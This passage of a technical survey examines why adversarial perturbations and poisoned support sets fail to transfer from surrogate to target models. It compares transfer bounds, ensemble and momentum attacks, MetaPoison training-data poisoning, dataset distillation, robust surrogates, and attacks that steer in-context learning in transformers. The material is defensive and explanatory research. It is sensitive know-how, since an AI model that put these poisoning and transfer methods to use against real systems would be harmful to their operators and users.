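Even when a shared perturbation exists, the attacker may have no way to find it. In the middle row of the table, the attacker can't tell from the surrogate that the target has weights $(2, -1)$. The weights could equally have been $(-2, 1)$, and then direction $(1, 0)$ would have helped the target instead of harming it. An attacker who doesn't know the target needs a single perturbation that works on most of the models the target might plausibly be. This is a stronger requirement than the surrogate sharing some perturbation with each of those models separately.

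Requiring one attack to work on every model is a stronger condition than requiring a shared attack for each pair, as three linear models show. Suppose their weight vectors have length 1 and point in directions 120 degrees apart. For any two of the models, some perturbation has half of the largest possible effect on each. But the three weight vectors add up to zero, so the effects of any perturbation on the three models also add up to zero, and no perturbation can harm all three. Someone who tested the models in pairs could therefore find overfitting every time, even though no single attack would have worked on all of them.

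Whether a failure counts as overfitting or mismatch also depends on the distribution from which fresh models are drawn. If the draws are only new training runs of one recipe, a failure on another architecture lies outside $G_\theta$ and is easily attributed to mismatch. If they come from all accurate image classifiers, the same failure looks like overfitting to a sample of one model. A claim that an attack overfits the surrogate should therefore specify which other models the attack was supposed to work on.

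### Formal bounds on transfer

Theorists who derive bounds on transfer have made different choices on this point. Their results concern ordinary classifiers, where the attacker perturbs the image to be classified and usually has several surrogate models.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, exchange the usual roles of models and data. In learning theory, the data are a random sample and the learner picks a model to fit them. Here, the $N$ surrogates are the random sample and the attacker picks an adversarial image $z$ to fit them. Let $L_E(z)$ be the average loss on the surrogates and $L_P(z)$ the expected loss over the whole distribution of models. If $z^*$ is the image within the limit that has the highest expected loss, the transferability error of $z$ is

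$$TE(z) = L_P(z^*) - L_P(z)$$

This is close to the shared-perturbation criterion expressed as a number, because it measures how much better another attack of the same size would have done across the models. The gaps defined earlier compare a single attack under two sets of conditions. A short argument connects the two quantities. Since the attacker chose $z$ to maximise the loss on the surrogates, $L_E(z) \ge L_E(z^*)$, and therefore

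$$TE(z) \le \big[L_P(z^*) - L_E(z^*)\big] + \big[L_E(z) - L_P(z)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much weaker the best attack is on the surrogates than on new models, and the second is the ordinary gap for the chosen attack. If both are small, the chosen attack works nearly as well on new models as the best available one. A large ordinary gap does not prove that the attacker missed a much better attack, because even the best one may lose much of its effect on new models.

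Yao and colleagues then bound this error. For independent surrogates, with probability at least $1 - p$,

$$TE(z) \le 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{36\beta^2}{N}\ln\frac{4\sqrt2}{p}}$$

where $\beta$ is the largest possible loss. The term $\mathcal{R}_N$ measures how closely an attacker could make the losses on the $N$ surrogates follow a random pattern of pluses and minuses, and for standard networks its upper bound shrinks as $N$ grows. If the surrogates depend on one another, a further factor makes the bound looser. Yao and colleagues conclude that attackers should use more surrogates, make them more varied, and keep them simpler when the attack overfits.

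The bound is very weak as a numerical guarantee. At 95 per cent confidence, its square-root term is about $\beta\sqrt{170/N}$ with $N$ surrogates. The error can't exceed $\beta$, the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative unless the attacker has more than about 170 surrogates. The largest ensemble in Yao and colleagues' experiments has 18. With one surrogate, as in the transfer experiment on Simple CNAPs, the square-root term alone is about $13\beta$.

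The terms in this bound all concern the attack and the sample of surrogates, not mismatch. Yao and colleagues do consider surrogates and targets with different parameter distributions, but they treat both as draws from a single distribution of models with low error. Mismatch is then absorbed into $L_P(z^*)$. If the models have no effective perturbation in common, even the best attack achieves little on average, so an attack that fails to transfer to any model can have a transferability error near zero. In the example with three linear models, every perturbation has an average effect of zero, so by this measure none could be improved.

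Another of their theorems is closer to the everyday idea of overfitting. It bounds the expected difference between $L_P$ and $L_E$ partly by the mutual information between the adversarial image and the surrogates' weights, which measures how much the image reveals about those weights. An image that reveals a lot about them probably reflects details of the surrogates that other models lack.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, reject the assumption of a single distribution. They give the example of a ResNet-50 as surrogate and a vision transformer as target, which may share training data but differ too much in architecture and training to count as draws from one distribution. They measure risk as the expected failure of the attack, so the attacker wants it to be low, and they split the risk on the target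 distribution $T$ into the risk on the surrogate distribution $S$ and a transfer gap:

$$R_T(x) = R_S(x) + \big[R_T(x) - R_S(x)\big]$$

Bounding each part separately gives

$$R_T(x) \le \max_{\|e\|_2 \le \rho} \hat R_S(x + e) + \frac{1}{c_1} D + c_2 r + \varepsilon_K$$

The first term is the attack's worst failure on the actual surrogates after any small further change $e$ to the image. It is small if the attack works and still works after such changes, which means the attack sits in a flat region of the loss. The last term, $\varepsilon_K$, accounts for the attacker having only $K$ surrogates. Both are attack-side terms, which an attacker can reduce with a better optimiser or more surrogates. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ trade off the remaining terms against each other, and $r$ is the highest failure rate on the surrogates at which an attack still counts as successful.

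The model-side term is $D$, which Zheng and colleagues call the adversarial model discrepancy. In its simplest form, it is the largest difference in average loss between surrogates and targets over all perturbed images that succeed on the surrogates. $D$ differs from mismatch because a small $D$ means that every attack that succeeds on the surrogates does about as well on the targets, whereas the models are mismatched only if no successful attack transfers. The example with two pixels has a large discrepancy without mismatch. Direction $(0, 1)$ has an effect of 2 on the surrogate and none on the target with weights $(1, 0)$, but direction $(1, 0)$ affects both equally. A small $D$ therefore rules out mismatch, but a large one is compatible with either explanation.

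An attacker also cannot calculate $D$ without access to the targets. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and use the term only as a guide to choosing varied surrogates. The term for the number of surrogates is no easier to use, because it divides by $K - 1$ and is therefore infinite for a single surrogate. It also grows with the number of pixels. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, with $\rho$ equal to the attacker's own limit, the attacker needs more than 500 surrogates to bring the term below 1, which is the largest possible loss in the simplest version.

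Part of this theory applies to poisoned support sets. The inequality linking transferability error to the two gaps requires only that the attacker maximise an average, so it still holds if the loss after adaptation replaces the loss on a perturbed image. It also holds if seed queries replace surrogates. An attacker can easily add seed queries by collecting more pictures, but each additional surrogate requires a whole training run, and Oldewage and colleagues computed each attack on just one surrogate. Neither bound gives a usable figure for such an attack, so experiments are needed to determine whether it overfitted.

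## The case for overfitting

A joint support attack adjusts many values using very little data. Twenty-five colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels contain 76,800 values (3,072 each), and the attacker sets them using a single trained network, one group of clean companions and one batch of seed queries. A classifier with that many parameters, fitted to so small a sample, could easily learn peculiarities of the sample and do worse elsewhere. The attack uses the same kind of gradient search, and the limit $\epsilon$ restrains it much as a cap on the size of the weights would restrain training. On this view, the weak result on ResNet18 B is an ordinary gap between training and test performance, and the attacker could narrow it by optimising on a larger and more varied sample.

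Most of the evidence comes from attacks on ordinary image classifiers. Researchers have spent about a decade trying to make these attacks transfer better, and many of their methods started from the view that attacks overfit the surrogate.

### Iterated and single-step attacks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported in 2017 that iterated attacks transfer less well than single-step ones. A single-step attack computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. An iterated attack, such as projected gradient descent, follows the surrogate's loss more closely, so it should be stronger.

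Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared a large number of published attacks under the same settings. They computed most of them on ResNet-50, the surrogate, for 1,000 images, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterated versions. The single-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2 per cent of the images, and the iterated attack fooled it on 99.6 per cent. On VGG-16, another convolutional network, the single-step attack succeeded on 54.6 per cent and the iterated attack on only 36.5 per cent. The iterated attack also did worse on all seven of the other undefended models. This pattern resembles overfitting, in which a classifier improves on its training data while getting worse on test data.

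Overfitting may not account for the whole difference. The single-step attack changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, whereas the iterated attack does so only when all ten steps move a pixel in the same direction. The iterated attack's changes are therefore smaller on average, which may explain some of the single-step attack's advantage on other models.

### Momentum, input variation and several surrogates

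The usual remedies all make the attacker average over something that the basic iterated attack holds fixed. Momentum averages over the steps of the search. The attacker keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the total instead of the latest gradient:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

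The factor $\mu$ sets how much weight past gradients keep. A kink in the surrogate's loss that affects the gradient at one step but not the next tends to cancel out, while a direction that raises the loss throughout the search accumulates. Later methods also average gradients at random points near the image, which moves the search towards flat regions of the loss.

In input variation, a form of data augmentation, the attacker changes the picture before computing each gradient. One early method resizes the picture at random and pads it back to a fixed size; others shift it, mask parts of it or mix in a little of another photograph. A perturbation that depends on an exact alignment between its pixels and the surrogate's filters stops working when the picture moves, so the search favours patterns that still work when it moves. Zheng and colleagues describe these transformations as a way to simulate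 different models, since resizing the picture before passing it to a network gives a slightly different function of the original.

With several surrogates, the attacker averages the outputs or losses of different networks, so the weights themselves vary. A feature of only one network's loss then contributes little to the gradient.

The table gives the success rates, in per cent, that Wang and colleagues measured. The last column gives the average across their four vision transformers, none of which served as a surrogate for these attacks.

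| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Mean of four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 16.0 |
| Iterated | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 12.3 |
| Iterated, with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 22.8 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7 | 71.0 | 27.5 | 40.5 |
| Momentum, four convolutional surrogates | 99.4 | 100.0 (also a surrogate) | 32.2 | 54.4 |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 81.6 |
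| Many random transformations (OPS) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 94.8 |

The rates include images that a model misclassifies even without an attack, so the 7.5 per cent on ViT may reflect very little transfer.

The last row matters most for choosing between overfitting and mismatch. OPS, like the basic iterated attack, used only ResNet-50 and stayed within 16/255. It fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8 per cent of the images and ViT on 90.6 per cent, so at least 90.4 per cent of the images have a perturbation that fools both. The iterated attack failed on ViT for more than nine images in ten, even though a shared perturbation existed for most of them, which is overfitting by the criterion set out earlier. Without the OPS result, this failure would have looked like mismatch, because a convolutional network and a transformer process images so differently.

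The contrast is sharper for targeted attacks, which try to produce one chosen wrong label. When Wang and colleagues averaged four convolutional surrogates in the basic way, the attack succeeded on at least 98.9 per cent of images for three of those surrogates, but on less than 1 per cent for every transformer. L2T, a method that learns which transformations to apply, used only ResNet-50 and reached between 41.5 and 93.6 per cent on the same transformers. Some of these gains come from heavier computation, since many recent methods evaluate the gradient on multiple copies of the image at every step, but the argument about shared perturbations depends only on the limit and the models.

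### How transfer grows with the number of surrogates

If surrogates play the part of training examples, transfer should improve as their number grows. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, start from this comparison. They drew between one and 64 surrogates from a pool of very different pretrained networks, computed targeted attacks with a limit of 8/255, and tested them on models outside the pool. Over this range, the success rate follows

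$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates and $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target and the setting. Each doubling of the number of surrogates thus adds about the same number of percentage points. With few surrogates, success depends heavily on which ones the attacker happens to draw, as a model trained on few examples depends on which examples it gets.

Liu and colleagues also noticed that simple averaging fails with many surrogates, because the gradients of the different networks almost cancel out and the search stops. They suspect that the gradients of normally trained networks point in largely random directions, and they needed an optimiser that favours agreement between the gradients. If they are right, an attacker who follows one network's gradient is mostly exploiting what is peculiar to that network.

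Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, measured an average cosine of about 0.006 between such gradients, so they are almost at right angles. As the earlier linear example showed, models at right angles can still share a strong perturbation, so the low cosine alone does not establish mismatch. Attacks on these networks do transfer. The team had 20 pretrained convolutional networks available as surrogates and tested on eight other models, including two transformers and four defended models. With momentum, an attack on four fixed surrogates succeeded on 72.6 per cent of images on average, and an attack on all 20 at every step succeeded on 93.2 per cent.

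They then tried drawing four of the 20 surrogates at random for each step. This takes about as much computation as using four fixed surrogates but raised the average success rate to 88.4 per cent. On one of the transformers, ViT-B, success went from 54.7 to 77.3 per cent, against 85.5 per cent with all 20 at once. Training on small random batches works for the same reason, because each step uses only a few examples but the whole run uses many.

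The benefit of random drawing depends on what else the attacker does. It added 8.5 points on average across eight transfer methods, but 15.8 points to momentum and only 3.0 to a method that already searches for flat regions. One would expect this difference if random drawing and flat-region search address the same weakness, although the flat-region method started at 92.9 per cent and had little room to improve.

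### Poisoned training data

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) studies a closer analogue of the joint support attack. The attacker poisons a training set of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images so that a network trained on it from scratch misclassifies one chosen photograph, for example a particular bird as a dog. This typically involves altering 500 dog pictures, or 1 per cent of the data, by up to 8 brightness levels plus a slight recolouring, while leaving the labels correct.

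Differentiating through a whole training run is impractical, so Huang and colleagues copy a partly trained surrogate, train the copy for two steps on the poisoned data, and measure its loss on the chosen photograph. They then differentiate that loss back through the two steps to the pixels of the poisoned images. The gradient follows the same chain rule as in the joint support attack, with two training steps in place of the meta-learner $g$.

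Poisons computed on a single surrogate overfitted to that network's weights at that stage of training and failed against newly initialised networks. An ensemble of 24 surrogates, each at a different epoch, solved this problem. The attacker averages the surrogates' losses, updates the poisons, and trains every surrogate for one more epoch. Any surrogate that has reached the end of its training schedule restarts from new random weights. In a test of ensemble size, success rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at about 24.

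This is the most direct evidence of overfitting to weights, because all the surrogates and victims share one architecture. The victims are fresh training runs, much like the draws that define $G_\theta$, and poisons of the same permitted size work on them once the attacker uses enough surrogates. The evidence that restarting helps is weaker. Poisons succeeded in 60 per cent of cases with restarts and in 51 per cent without. If each figure comes from 100 training runs, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 9-point difference could be due to chance.

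The poisons also transferred between architectures, but not equally in both directions. Those computed on ResNet20 succeeded on other architectures more than 70 per cent of the time, while those computed on VGG13 worked much less well on ResNet20 than ResNet20's did on VGG13. Mismatch does not easily explain this, because whether two models share a perturbation does not depend on which one is the surrogate. ResNet20's poisons work on both networks, so shared poisons exist, but the attack on VGG13 failed to find them. Huang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation, which VGG13 lacked, may act as a regulariser while the attacker computes the poisons.

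Other results from the same experiments count against a simple version of the overfitting view. Longer optimisation did not make the poisons more specialised, since success on new victims kept rising up to 200 steps even though the loss on the surrogates stopped falling after about 25. Looking two to nine steps ahead in training gave similar results, and looking 12 ahead did slightly better, although Huang and colleagues, who ran the test, argue that the short two-step look-ahead helps to prevent overfitting. Similarly, Wang, Ge and colleagues associate faster convergence with better transfer in attacks on ordinary classifiers. Optimising on too few models is therefore a bigger concern for an attacker than optimising for too long.

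These poisons also did not depend heavily on one another. Huang and colleagues took 500 at random from a set of 5,000 that they had optimised together, and these did more damage than 500 optimised as a complete set. If the poisons had worked only in exact combination, removing nine tenths of them should have made the rest ineffective. The joint support attack may be more sensitive to losing images, since it has far fewer of them and no ensemble to discourage dependence between them.

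In few-shot learning itself, the backdoor study described earlier also found a large benefit from using several surrogates.

### Distilled datasets

Dataset distillation optimises training images for a benign purpose, which is to replace a large dataset with a few synthetic images that train a network almost as well. In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018) update a network with starting weights $\theta_0$ by a gradient step on the synthetic images $\tilde x$, measure its loss on the real data, and adjust the pixels of $\tilde x$ to reduce that loss. Like a poisoned support set, the result is a small set of images optimised through a learning process.

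For one fixed starting point, ten synthetic digits trained a small network to 94 per cent accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99 per cent for the full 60,000 images. The same images did not work well from other starting points, and they often looked like random noise. Wang and colleagues then averaged over random starting points during the optimisation:

$$\min_{\tilde x,\, \tilde\eta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\Big[\ell\big(x,\; \theta_0 - \tilde\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_0}\ell(\tilde x, \theta_0)\big)\Big]$$

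Here $\tilde\eta$ is a learning rate optimised along with the images. The new images worked from unseen starting weights and often showed recognisable features of each class. *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019) reports the same change from noise to clearer patterns and explains that images made for one set of starting weights contain information about those weights as well as about the data. Making the images work more widely lowered accuracy, however, and networks with unknown random starting weights reached only 80 per cent when trained on 100 synthetic digits.

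A calculation by Wang and colleagues suggests that part of this price is unavoidable. For linear regression with $D$ features and $M$ synthetic examples, with inputs $\tilde d$ and target values $\tilde t$, one gradient step gives

$$\theta_1 = \Big(I - \frac{\tilde\eta}{M}\tilde d^{\top}\tilde d\Big)\theta_0 + \frac{\tilde\eta}{M}\tilde d^{\top}\tilde t$$

The result is right from every starting point only if the term in brackets vanishes. That requires $\tilde d^{\top}\tilde d$ to have rank $D$, which is impossible with fewer than $D$ examples. A smaller set can work for some starting points but not all, however well the attacker or distiller optimises it. By the earlier criterion, this is mismatch across the whole family of models. Real support sets are also small, so a similar limit could apply to them, but Simple CNAPs adapts by a forward pass, so the calculation doesn't carry over directly.

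Changing the architecture also lowers accuracy. *Hyperbolic Dataset Distillation* (2025) compares several established methods on CIFAR-10, with ten synthetic images per class. The first column shows ConvNet, the kind of small network that researchers normally use for distillation because the optimisation takes so much compute. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Distillation method | ConvNet | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
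|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 52.1 | 35.9 | 43.2 | 35.9 |
| KIP | 47.6 | 24.4 | 42.1 | 36.8 |
| DM | 48.9 | 38.8 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| IDM | 53.0 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 44.6 |

Every method loses accuracy on networks other than ConvNet, but the size of the loss depends on the method. DSA beats DM by 3.2 points on ConvNet but trails it by 5.3 on ResNet18, because DSA loses 16.2 points between the two networks and DM loses 7.7. Both methods are tested on the same two networks, so a difference between the networks can't explain why DSA loses more. More of the accuracy from DSA's images seems to depend on features that only ConvNet can use.

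More recent work reports losses of similar or greater size. Unlike *Hyperbolic Dataset Distillation*, which concerns single labels, *Multimodal Dataset Distillation via Phased Teacher Models* (2026) distils pairs of images and captions and tests how well a model matches them. An existing method, LoRS, scored an average of 34.3 with the image and text networks used for distillation. The score fell to 26.7 when the text network was replaced with a smaller, related one, and to 17.0 when the image network was replaced instead. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) reports that cutting the synthetic version of ImageNet-1K from 50 to ten images per class reduced the accuracy of two vision transformers by more than 40 per cent, while convolutional networks declined about as much as ResNet-18.

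These losses are harder to interpret than the reversal between DSA and DM. Transformers generally need more data than convolutional networks, so they might also have collapsed on ten real photographs per class. That would be a difference in susceptibility, not overfitting. Distillers also change pixels without a limit, which leaves more room for overfitting than an attacker has.

### The objection that remedies bring surrogates closer to the target

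Someone who favours the mismatch explanation can accept nearly all of these results. Adding surrogates gives the attacker a larger sample, but it also raises the chance that one of them resembles the target. If transfer improves because of that resemblance, the original surrogate was too different from the target, and the added surrogates helped by reducing the mismatch. The attack that Zheng and colleagues built from their bound combines varied surrogates with a search for flat regions. Each part improved transfer on its own, so better transfer alone doesn't identify the cause.

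Yang and colleagues compared surrogates from one family with a mixed group, which provides a partial test. The next table shows the average success, in per cent, over the six of their targets that were never surrogates in this comparison.

| Surrogates | Three models | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| VGGs | 49.8 | 55.2 |
| DenseNets | 65.2 | 69.9 |
| Dual path networks | 63.4 | 67.4 |
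| Mixed group, all four families | 65.5 | 71.9 |

Four models from different families do better than four from any one family, as the objection predicts, but the lead over the best single family is only 2 points. Adding a fourth model from the same family gains 4 to 6 points. Another ResNet hardly makes a group of ResNets more like a vision transformer, but it gives the attacker one more model to average over. MetaPoison found a much larger effect with 24 surrogates that all had the same architecture, which also points to overfitting.

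Other remedies add no surrogates. Momentum, resizing and OPS improved transfer from ResNet-50 to transformers without using any information about transformers. Even if resizing is counted as turning ResNet-50 into a set of new surrogates, nothing makes those surrogates more like ViT in particular. Liu and colleagues did add surrogates, all normally trained, and found that this raised success against adversarially trained models by more than 20 per cent, although none of the surrogates had been through adversarial training. In distillation, *DIVER* (2026) attributes poor transfer to pixel patterns that overfit the distilling architecture. It passes the finished images through a pretrained image generator, which improves their performance on other architectures without adding a surrogate.

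The objection also confuses how an attacker finds a shared perturbation with whether one exists. Suppose extra surrogates helped only because one of them resembled the target. If the resulting perturbation harms both the original surrogate and the target within the same limit, then a shared perturbation already existed, and the original attack overfitted by failing to find it.

This reply works only for pairs of models on which a remedy has succeeded. OPS has succeeded for ResNet-50 and ViT on most images, but it perturbs the image that the model classifies. In Scenario C of the transfer experiment, a shared perturbation would have to corrupt two versions of Simple CNAPs through their class averages while half of the support images stayed clean.

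## The case for mismatch

An attacker who sees only the surrogate changes pixels in whatever way raises the surrogate's loss. Those changes harm the target only to the extent that the target responds to them in the same way. If the two networks rely on different details of a photograph, much of the attack has no effect on the target. On this view, ResNet18 B resists the poisoned support sets because it is a different network, and the attacker could not have learned what it responds to by using more seed queries or a better optimiser. Oldewage and colleagues took this possibility seriously and tried relabelling to align the two models' decision boundaries.

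### Gradient alignment

For small changes to an image, a model's loss is roughly linear. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss with respect to the pixels. An attacker who may make a change of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ moves along $g_s$, and the target's loss then rises by

$$\Delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|} = \epsilon\,\|g_t\|\,R, \qquad R = \frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|\,\|g_t\|}$$

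$R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the attack lowers the target's loss. An attacker with access to the target could raise the target's loss by $\epsilon\|g_t\|$, so $R$ is the share of this white-box effect that remains after transfer.

Suppose the surrogate's gradient is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. A target with gradient $(4, 3)$ has an alignment of $24/25 = 0.96$, and the transferred attack raises its loss by 0.48, while a direct attack would raise it by 0.50. A target with gradient $(12, -5)$ has an alignment of only $16/65 \approx 0.25$. The transferred attack raises its loss by 0.32, less than for the first target, even though a direct attack would raise it by 1.30.

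The attacks on support sets limit the change to each pixel instead of the overall length. The attacker then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of $g_s$, and the surviving share is

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{t,i}}{\sum_i |g_{t,i}|}$$

For the same two targets, this gives 1 and 0.41. The order is unchanged, but a published cosine only roughly predicts such an attack's effect.

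Low alignment does not establish mismatch as defined earlier, because it concerns only the surrogate's own best attack. Changing only the first pixel would raise the surrogate's loss by 0.3 and the second target's loss by 1.2, so a shared perturbation exists.

### Three factors behind transfer

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018; published at USENIX Security 2019) derives this relation for both evasion, where the attacker changes the image to be classified, and poisoning. For poisoning, it replaces the loss on one image with the loss on clean validation data after the learner has trained on the poisoned set. The gradient then passes through the learner's response to its training data, as in the joint support attack.

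They name three factors. The first is the size of the target's gradient, $\|g_t\|$, which corresponds to the target's susceptibility and determines how much harm any attack can do. The second is the alignment $R$, which determines how much of that harm the surrogate's attack achieves. The third is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which they define as the variance of the loss at the attack point when the surrogate is retrained on fresh samples of the same data.

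Variability does not appear in the linear formula, where the loss has no local peaks. It matters in practice because the loss that real attackers try to increase does have them. A complex surrogate, meaning one that can fit its training data very closely, may have a peak near the image that disappears when the same classifier is retrained on other data. An attack that stops at such a peak fails even against the retrained copy. This failure is overfitting to the surrogate's weights, so surrogate complexity is relevant to both the overfitting and mismatch explanations.

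In the evasion experiments, Demontis and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten eights from nines, with a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each. Surrogates and targets had separate training sets of 5,900 images. Attacks made on the simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even when the surrogates had a fifth of the training data. These surrogates also had less variable losses. The better aligned two models were, the closer a transferred attack came to the error rate of a direct attack.

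Poisoning attacks, which added up to 125 poisoned digits to a training set of 500, gave a different pattern. The best surrogates were generally those whose complexity matched the target's. Among support vector machines, a family of linear and kernel classifiers, attacks built on surrogates with more variable losses transferred better. If overfitting to an uneven loss were the main obstacle, smoother surrogates should have worked better. Demontis and colleagues conclude that alignment matters more than variability for poisoning, and this is probably the best support for the mismatch view from outside few-shot learning.

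However, this evidence comes from simple models. All the poisoning surrogates were linear or kernel classifiers, and neural networks appeared only as targets. The networks resisted poison from the simplest linear surrogates, but they were never attacked directly, so it is unclear whether they were badly aligned with those surrogates or just hard to poison. On a second dataset, of faces, the simple and complex surrogates did not differ reliably. Some transferred poisons also did more damage than direct ones, which is impossible under the linear formula because $R$ can't exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to smoother surrogates helping the attacker find better optima.

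The formula is an even rougher guide for deep networks. Given the near-zero cosines that Yang and colleagues measured, it would predict almost no transfer.

### Robust surrogates

If alignment limits transfer, the best surrogate should depend on the target. Two recent studies test this with adversarially trained models, which are trained on attacked images to make them robust.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) computed attacks on four small networks and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each network. The attacks were computed on 2,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation limit of 16/255, using momentum and gradients averaged over darker copies of each image.

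Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 models. Their defended models came from a public benchmark and used a range of defences. They limited perturbations to 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, in per cent, so lower numbers mean better transfer. The column with the 16/255 limit comes from Awad and colleagues. The other two come from Fenaux and colleagues and use their defended surrogate of median robustness.

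| Surrogate | Target | ImageNet, 16/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 32.9 | 42.6 | 22.6 |
| Defended | Undefended | 26.6 | 67.6 | 73.2 |
| Undefended | Defended | 48.1 | 70.0 | 85.2 |
| Defended | Defended | 13.2 | 67.4 | 78.7 |

Both studies find that defended surrogates work better against defended targets. In the second study, the advantage is larger than it looks because the defended targets classify only 71.7 per cent of ImageNet pictures and 87.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly without any attack. Measured from that baseline, the defended surrogate lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by 9.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the undefended ones.

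The studies disagree about undefended targets, where Awad and colleagues still find an advantage for defended surrogates and Fenaux and colleagues find a large disadvantage. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against changes of only 2/255, then attacked with changes eight times as large. These lightly defended models may still closely resemble ordinary ones, and the large attack limit lets the attacker change features that most networks use. The studies also used different attacks and undefended surrogates, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

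Fenaux and colleagues also report that a surrogate's robustness does not correlate with transfer. This is compatible with the other paper, because their test compared only defended surrogates with one another. They picked ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the least to the most robust, and used each to attack all the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

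The reversal in the second study favours mismatch. Attacks from undefended surrogates work better than those from defended surrogates against undefended targets, but worse against defended targets. If surrogates differed only in how general their attacks were, the better surrogate would be better against every target. An attack called LGV fits the same pattern. It first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, which Fenaux and colleagues think undoes the defence. LGV cut the accuracy of undefended targets to 8.1 per cent from the median defended CIFAR-10 surrogate, while no other attack from that surrogate brought it below 70 per cent.

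Awad and colleagues explain their result by shared features. On a picture of an ostrich, their adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. An attack on the parts that many networks use should harm many networks. A few example pictures are weak evidence for this, but the exceptions they found also support it. Ordinary surrogates did well against larger members of their own family, such as a small vision transformer against a bigger one. The averages don't show whether attacks from a robust surrogate also fool the ordinarily trained version of the same network. If they do, a transferable perturbation was also available to an attacker using the ordinary version, and that attack failed to transfer because it overfit.

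### The adaptation step as a second source of mismatch

Two ordinary classifiers can differ only in how they respond to an input image, but few-shot learners can also differ in how they turn a support set into a classifier. The joint attack's gradient passes through this adaptation step, which may differ between two learners even if they extract identical features.

Suppose two learners reduce each picture to the same single number, but one represents a class by the average of its support images and the other by their median. With five images at 0, both place the class at 0, and they may be hard to tell apart on clean data. An attacker who moves one image to 10 shifts the average to 2 but leaves the median at 0. The poison doesn't transfer to the learner that uses the median, even though both learners use the same features.

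Switching off the FiLM layers in Simple CNAPs changes the features as well as the adaptation step, so it isolates that step less cleanly than the average and the median do.

### Attacks on in-context learners

Transformers trained for linear regression come closer to isolating model mismatch, because the learners all receive the same plain vectors instead of images. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar and colleagues gave a transformer 40 examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of an unknown linear function with 20 inputs, then asked it to predict the value at a query $x_q$. The attacker could change a few of the examples by any amount to push the prediction to a chosen wrong value $y_{\text{bad}}$.

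The simplest model they study is a transformer with a single linear layer, which in effect performs one step of gradient descent on the examples. With $M$ examples and a learned matrix $W$, it predicts

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i^{\top} W x_q$$

Each example adds its own term to this sum, so replacing one example is enough to reach any value. The attacker needs

$$y_{\text{adv}}\, x_{\text{adv}}^{\top} W x_q = M\,y_{\text{bad}} - \sum_{i=2}^{M} y_i\, x_i^{\top} W x_q$$

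and can solve this for either the inputs or the label. Examples computed this way steered trained linear transformers almost exactly to $y_{\text{bad}}$. They did not steer larger transformers of the GPT-2 type there, at any depth tested, although they did make those models' predictions much less accurate. By the measure used for few-shot classifiers, where any error counts, that would be a successful transfer.

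Anwar and colleagues then attacked the GPT-2 models directly by rewriting the inputs of three examples, and tested the attacks on models that differed only in random seed. The attacks transferred quite well between models with three or six layers, but progressively worse as the models grew. Attacks on the labels of seven examples followed the same pattern. Attacks also transferred between small and medium models, but those from the largest models transferred poorly to models of every size.

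On the mismatch view, larger transformers can learn different ways of doing regression, and models trained from different seeds learn different ones. The overfitting view also fits the poor transfer, because each attack used one set of weights and a deeper surrogate probably has a more uneven loss. Demontis and colleagues would expect evasion attacks to transfer badly from such a surrogate. Anwar and colleagues say that the cause is unclear, and that the models might even run the same algorithm with different parameters.

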